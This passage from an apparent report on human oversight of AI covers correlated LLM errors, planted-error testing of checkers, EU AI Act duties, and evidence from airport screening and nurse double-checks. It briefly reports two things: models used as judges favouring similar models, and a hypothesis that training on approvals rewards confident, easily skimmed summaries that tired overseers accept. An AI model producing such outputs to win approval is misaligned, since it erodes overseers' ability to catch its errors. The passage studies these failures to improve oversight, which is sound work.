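The Pentagon's staff knew that Claude was going, but suppliers also update models with little announcement. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Vikram Mohanty, Jude Lim and Kurt Luther (2025) examined whether users notice when the underlying model changes in facial recognition software that helps people identify the subjects of historical photographs. They tested this in an online experiment, then asked users of a working system to keep diaries about it.

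People found the changes hard to notice. The diary-keepers developed different theories about what the software was doing, and the model also affected how they worked and how well they performed. The difficulty is probably general, although identifying old photographs is very different from intelligence analysis. Users can rarely tell from a single answer which version produced it, and an error that looks like any other answer gives them no reason to suspect a new model.

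So an organisation can't count on its staff to report that a system has started to behave differently. It needs the supplier to notify it whenever the model changes, or a fixed set of test cases to run every week or so. Michael says the lead among AI companies changes "every month", and perhaps every week, which is why he wants the Pentagon to have several models. If the Pentagon switches to the leading model that often, its staff will often be checking for the errors of a model they no longer use.

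### Errors that different models share

In the example, both models got 20 of the same cases wrong. If the new model's 50 errors had fallen at random, only about five would have been on cases the old one got wrong. Real language models also share errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but large and accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies.

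Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that accounts for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. They found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

The 60% is less dramatic than it sounds, because two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models are also far more likely to pick some wrong options than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two models that are both right will count as sharing an error. The models tested are now old, and the limited evidence from 2026 is mixed. The three recent models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried on their film questions all failed on Monica's car but were often right on the rest. Nobody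 has published such a comparison for classified military work.

Shared errors make a human check more effective and a check by a second model less effective. If a replacement fails where its predecessor did, the staff's knowledge of the old model's errors remains useful. In the example, if only five errors had been shared, 45 would have been new and the checkers would have missed 37 in total, not 28. But buying a different model doesn't remove the shared errors, and comparing the models may not reveal them.

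Suppose an organisation runs two models on 1,000 cases and has a person review only those on which they disagree. Each model makes 50 errors, 20 of them on the same cases, and in 12 of those both give the same wrong answer. The models disagree on 68 cases, which include 38 of the first model's 50 errors. The reviewer finds the first model wrong more than half the time, and so has more reason to pay attention than someone reading 1,000 mostly correct outputs. That would be a good use of a second supplier. But the other 12 errors go unreviewed because the models agree, and anyone who looked at those answers later would have more reason to believe them than if only one model had produced them.

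Even two models with nothing in common would both have mistaken the school at Minab for a naval building if they had used the same database. Comparing models can expose a model's errors but is much less likely to expose an error in the records they all use.

### Requalifying the system and its users

An organisation that changes models could treat the new model and its users as a team that has to qualify again. It isn't clear that Claude and its users at the Pentagon ever qualified in the first place. According to Washington Technology, Anthropic was concerned that people without the training to evaluate Claude's output might be using it. An Anthropic official said the main worry was that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, and that it had no way of knowing how the military used its tools. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to stress these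 points. But if they are true, only the Pentagon could have run the qualifying tests.

The organisation would start by running the new model on old cases with known answers, then list those the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It has to test the complete workflow, because developers usually rewrite prompts and connections when they change the model. It should also run each case several times. A contractor complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time.

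The correct answers for a test must come from a source other than the records being tested. If CENTCOM had scored a new model against its own target database before the war, it would have marked "naval building" as correct for the Minab school.

The list of new errors can then be used to brief staff, a kind of briefing that Patriot's crews never had in 2003. A useful briefing would show staff actual wrong outputs and let them practise spotting the signs that each one is wrong. It would also tell them which of the old model's faults the new model doesn't have, so that they stop overriding answers that are now right.

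The last step is to plant known mistakes among real outputs and measure the share that people catch, because a briefing may not change what people do under pressure. The best planted errors come from the new model's own failures on the old cases, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Some should be kinds of error that the briefing didn't cover, or the test will measure only whether people remember the briefing. In targeting or medicine, the organisation must also be certain that it will remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, so running the test in an exercise is safer than in live work.

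### Planted errors in airport baggage screening

Airports have used planted errors to test screeners for decades. In a method called threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the weapon they reported was artificial, or that they missed one. The airport can measure how often screeners catch the planted weapons, and screeners get feedback that they would almost never get after missing a real one.

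Laboratory experiments suggest why this should help. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners, so professional training doesn't remove it.

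Wolfe and colleagues tested several remedies in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), and most failed. One that worked was a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. Afterwards, people missed fewer rare targets, even without feedback. Rarity had mainly made them less willing to report a target, and had not made them worse at telling targets from clutter. The practice restored that willingness, so it would be expected to cause more false alarms too. An organisation that plants errors therefore also has to count how often its checkers override correct outputs.

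Planted images are less reliable as a way of grading individuals. A screener who happens to get three easy guns will look better than one who gets three dismantled bombs. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) studied records from real screening and concluded that airports need to pool a lot of data for each screener. They also concluded that airports need a large library of images that represents the real threats and allows for how hard each one is to see.

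A good score on planted images also measures only one step of the process. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, years after American airports adopted the method. One investigator had a fake bomb taped to his back, which skill at reading X-ray images of bags would not have revealed. Similarly, an analyst could catch every planted error in a model's summaries, but an outdated record would remain uncorrected if, as at Minab, nobody was responsible for correcting it.

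### How much a small test can show

Suppose an organisation plants 40 errors after a change of model and its staff catch 26. The catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. If the organisation requires 80%, its staff probably fall short. But the result doesn't show that they got worse. Even if they had caught 32 of 40 with the old model, the difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance. Estimating the catch rate to within about five points either way would take about 350 planted errors.

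The interval also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If four people checked ten each and one of them was careless, the true uncertainty is larger. An organisation can learn more from a small test by looking at which errors people missed. If staff catch 18 of 20 errors of the kind the old model made and 8 of 20 of the new kind, the total is still 26, but the difference is much too large to be explained by chance, and the organisation can see that its next briefing should cover the new kind.

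With testing like this, redundancy takes more work than Michael's remarks suggest. Three models that each change four times a year would need 12 rounds of testing a year, or 480 planted errors at 40 a round. Staff who split their work equally among the three would see a third as many of each model's mistakes, so they would take three times as long to learn them. The Pentagon could limit both problems by using one model for each task and keeping the others in reserve, but staff would still need to practice with a reserve model before they had to depend on it.

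## Rules that require a human check, in EU law and in hospitals

Organisations that plant errors to test their checkers usually do so by choice. Lawmakers have mostly just required a person to oversee the system or approve its output. An organisation can easily obey such a rule on paper. Some of the best evidence on whether these rules produce effective checks comes from hospitals, which required nurses to check each other's work long before AI arrived.

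### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, policing and border control. Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly about providers, the companies that supply these systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each with a test that could show whether they can do it. The tests are illustrations and not part of the law.

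| Overseers must be able to | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Ask them which kinds of case it will get wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Plant errors and measure the catch rate |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask what a given score means for a real case |
| Decide not to use it, or override its output | Compare how often they override wrong and right outputs |
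| Intervene, or stop it safely | Run an unannounced drill |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of AI errors that human overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that a requirement without such a minimum is hard to check with traditional compliance testing. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but has to test the staff to find out whether they would press it at the right moment.

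The duty on automation bias looks the weakest, because it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. People can know about a bias and still have it. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still scored much lower when the advice contained errors. It is unclear whether a provider could meet this duty with an on-screen warning.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer accepts 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 16%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure stays near 40%. "Separately" seems to mean that the reviewers shouldn't confer, but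 both can start from the system's proposed match. The article doesn't require them to compare several faces without knowing which one the system chose.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match is most likely to get someone detained. It doesn't apply there if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months. The article doesn't mention time for oversight, though "support" could include it, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

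None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force six days before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems, including those for biometrics, employment and migration, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products already covered by safety law has until 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists medical devices in this group, so many diagnostic systems will have the later date.

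The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that compliance was more burdensome than lawmakers had expected because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. It also softens a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures that support the development of that knowledge. Article 26 will still require deployers of high-risk systems to choose trained overseers.

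### The military declaration

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The nearest equivalent for those is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed in 2023. It isn't legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint it with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

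In paragraph G, these countries agree that they should train anyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help people make sound judgements in context and to reduce automation bias. Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks write that this understanding will reduce the risk. The West Point results give that claim little support, because knowledge of AI seemed to make little difference.

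Paragraph I calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life, but paragraph G calls only for training people. An armed force could follow both without ever measuring how many wrong recommendations its officers catch. A UN draft on autonomous weapons from May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues also quote, would have states "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, and detecting it would require some kind of measurement. Neither text directly addresses a commander who understands a warning and overrides it to save time, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

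### Green's case against oversight rules

All these texts assume that a suitable person can catch the system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

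Green argues that none of the three approaches works reliably. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without checking it. Discretion helps only if people override the right outputs, and most studies find that they don't. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Two officers who both trusted the system that much would be poor reviewers, even together. None of the seven policies precisely defines "meaningful" input.

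As a rough test, some official guidance counts a decision as automated if staff agree with the system too often. But if a system is right 98% of the time, perfect checkers would agree with it 98% of the time and might fail the test.

Green's second argument is that these rules do harm even when people follow them, because they make a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a judge's discretion doesn't make the score more accurate, and Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence and has to be good enough to justify its influence if it does.

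The rules can also shift blame to the people with the least control. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a face match that was clearly wrong. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, who had done poor work but hadn't chosen the system. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

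Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then to obtain public approval before using it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agencies. It would also have required a test of the assumption that Patriot's operators would catch its mistakes.

The evidence doesn't rule out effective human oversight. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and says that how far oversight can be improved is an open empirical question. Some of the evidence against human judgement is also hard to interpret. US judges often detained people whom an algorithm recommended for release, but it is hard to say which of those decisions were mistakes because nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if free.

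Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for a forecast of reoffending, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. It is much less plausible for a chatbot's arithmetic, or for a record that labels a school as a naval building, because a person can check either against something outside the system. A duty to check therefore makes more sense for outputs like these than for forecasts.

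### AI agents and tired overseers

Oversight becomes harder when the system acts as well as advises. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software and often ask the user to approve some actions. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument starts with the workload of an agent's user, who is trying to get something done while also judging whether each step is correct and safe. The agent's plans and actions appear faster than anyone can read them. Requests for approval arrive so often that people stop reading them. Over time, people also do less of the underlying work and lose the skill needed to spot a mistake.

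In training, developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments, so the steps depend on other people's evidence. Developers' own accounts and some studies support the part about workload and fatigue. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, at least in colonoscopy. The training loop is a reasonable hypothesis, since research the paper cites finds that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but the paper doesn't show that this loop has occurred with approvals.

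Their many proposals fall roughly into four groups.

| Aim | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Make people think before approving | Record one's own view first; ask what evidence would change one's mind |
| Ask for fewer, better approvals | Limit what the agent may do alone; group related actions into one review; let software check what needs no judgement |
| Measure the check | Track review time, overrides and requests for evidence; plant errors |
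| Protect the checker | Breaks, rotation, practice without AI, no output targets that discourage care, and no approval by someone who benefits from it |

An advantage of breaks and rotation is that they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. Most of the measurements are ambiguous by themselves. If overrides fall from 5% to 2%, the checkers may have stopped looking or the agent may have improved, and faster reviews may reflect carelessness or skill. Planted errors can help distinguish between these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

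They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, replying that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The better explanations that others hope will solve the problem also require the user's attention, and a convincing explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

### A duty with conditions attached

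Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires much more than a signature. Under Article 26, a hospital that gave oversight to an untrained clerk would break the law even if the clerk signed every form. According to Green, European data protection authorities similarly wrote that oversight under an earlier law must be more than "a token gesture".

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes what such a duty might involve for pathologists who use AI to diagnose a bone marrow cancer. They would have to explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it entered the patient's record. The software would make it easy to disagree, the hospital would audit errors, and the pathologists would keep up their skill at reading slides. Gitau argues for these measures from how the work is done and has no data on whether they catch errors.

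The reply is right about the law and somewhat weakens Green's argument. Police and judges who were free to reject an algorithm's output may still have lacked time, good evidence or feedback on their mistakes. But even well-trained staff with clear instructions may not carry out a written duty as intended. Medicine checks by hospital nurses are a good test of this.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription and the medicine without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second part of that conclusion, such as the name of the drug or the dose.

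Westbrook and colleagues studied these checks at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses and included a flow chart explaining that the check had to be independent.

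| What happened when policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 | 6.5% |

Two nurses almost always checked the medicine, as the rule required, but they hardly ever followed the part of the rule meant to make the second nurse useful. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The researchers counted departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions as errors, so not all of them involved a wrong drug or dose. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that added up to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

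After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is therefore possible. The study can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses did so few of them.

Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy left the choice to them. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But nurses were also more likely to choose a double check when they weren't multitasking, and those calmer moments may have been safer anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking but couldn't measure everything that made a nurse ask for help.

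### When the second check really is independent

A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested independent double-checking, which the Sydney nurses had rarely done. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to prepare medicines with planted errors. Each pair used both a single-check and an independent double-check procedure. The table shows the share of errors they caught.

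| | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Checking independently helped overall, but less than one might hope. If each nurse caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were unrelated, the second check would remove about two-thirds of the first nurse's misses, and the two together would catch about 89% of errors. In practice, the second check removed only about a third of the misses, presumably because some errors were hard for everyone to see.

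Another reason is that some nurses tried less hard with a partner. The newer nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Their overall results were slightly worse with double checks, which could be chance, but they clearly didn't benefit as the experienced nurses did. The double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

These catch rates are probably higher than those on a ward. The trial had more than one planted error for every two doses, and the nurses knew they were in a simulation. The airport screening research suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

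An older simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than nurses checking alone, though the pairs still missed many. In one comparison, 7 of 21 pairs found the error, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. With so few pairs, even that difference could be due to chance.

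*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. The review also found no study of whether double checks reduce harm to patients. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* interprets the better studies more favourably and argues for keeping independent checks but using them selectively. Both positions fit the evidence, because most of it comes from checks that may not have been independent.

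Nurses skip or weaken the check mostly for practical reasons. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free second nurse. Nurses also skip checks they think are unnecessary. Training with visual reminders, regular feedback and audits using barcode records each increased compliance in some studies, though the evaluations were limited. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks mainly in riskier situations and providing enough staff to do them.

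Concentrating checks on risky medicines is sensible if it gives nurses time to do them properly. However, in a recent survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no double check weren't significantly worse than those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks themselves made the difference. Units with many errors may have introduced the checks in response, and others may report fewer of their mistakes.

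### What a real check needs

Independent judgement has the most direct experimental support of the conditions for a real check, from the nursing trial and the experiment with meal choices in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. But newer nurses didn't benefit, and the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study did no better when they answered first. The independent judgement of a checker who isn't good at the task will often be wrong.

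The argument that human checkers need access to the evidence rests mainly on logic and on accidents. A checker can't discover that a building is a school from a file that lists it as a naval facility. Access isn't enough, though. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study had working instruments and still missed faults. Checkers also need evidence other than the system's own account of its reasoning. Green cites several studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and citations had much the same effect on the physicians using CORA.

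The evidence on whether time pressure weakens human checking is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's study, a 30-second limit didn't make people follow a wrong chatbot more often, but fewer of those who rejected its answer found the right one. Nurses cite workload as a reason for skipping checks, which is plausible but doesn't show how many errors extra time would prevent. An organisation can at least calculate whether its staff have time for the checks it requires. If a proper check takes six minutes, a nurse can't do 30 checks properly in an hour.

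The case for giving human checkers authority to refuse rests mostly on argument, and formal authority clearly isn't enough. The London police could reject any match. Zhao and colleagues mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation, so they may not use the authority they have. On USS Vincennes, one officer's warning that the aircraft might be commercial didn't change the decision to fire. The warning would have had more force if the rules had required someone to resolve it before the ship fired, at least when there was time. But such a rule can be dangerous during a real attack, and nobody has tested it in these settings.

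The case for recording overrides and waivers also rests largely on argument rather than evidence. The barcode audits offer some support by showing that more nurses did the check, but they don't show that it caught more errors. A useful record would include what the checker concluded before seeing the system's answer, what they changed and whether they turned out to be right. For a waiver, it would include who skipped the check, what warning they saw and why they skipped it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short to establish whether some checkers were right, since a cancer missed at screening may take two years to appear.

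Recording only that a check took place can be misleading. The Sydney hospital would have reported 94% compliance with its policy if it had counted every dose that two nurses checked, but the observers found that only 1% of the doses received the check the policy described.
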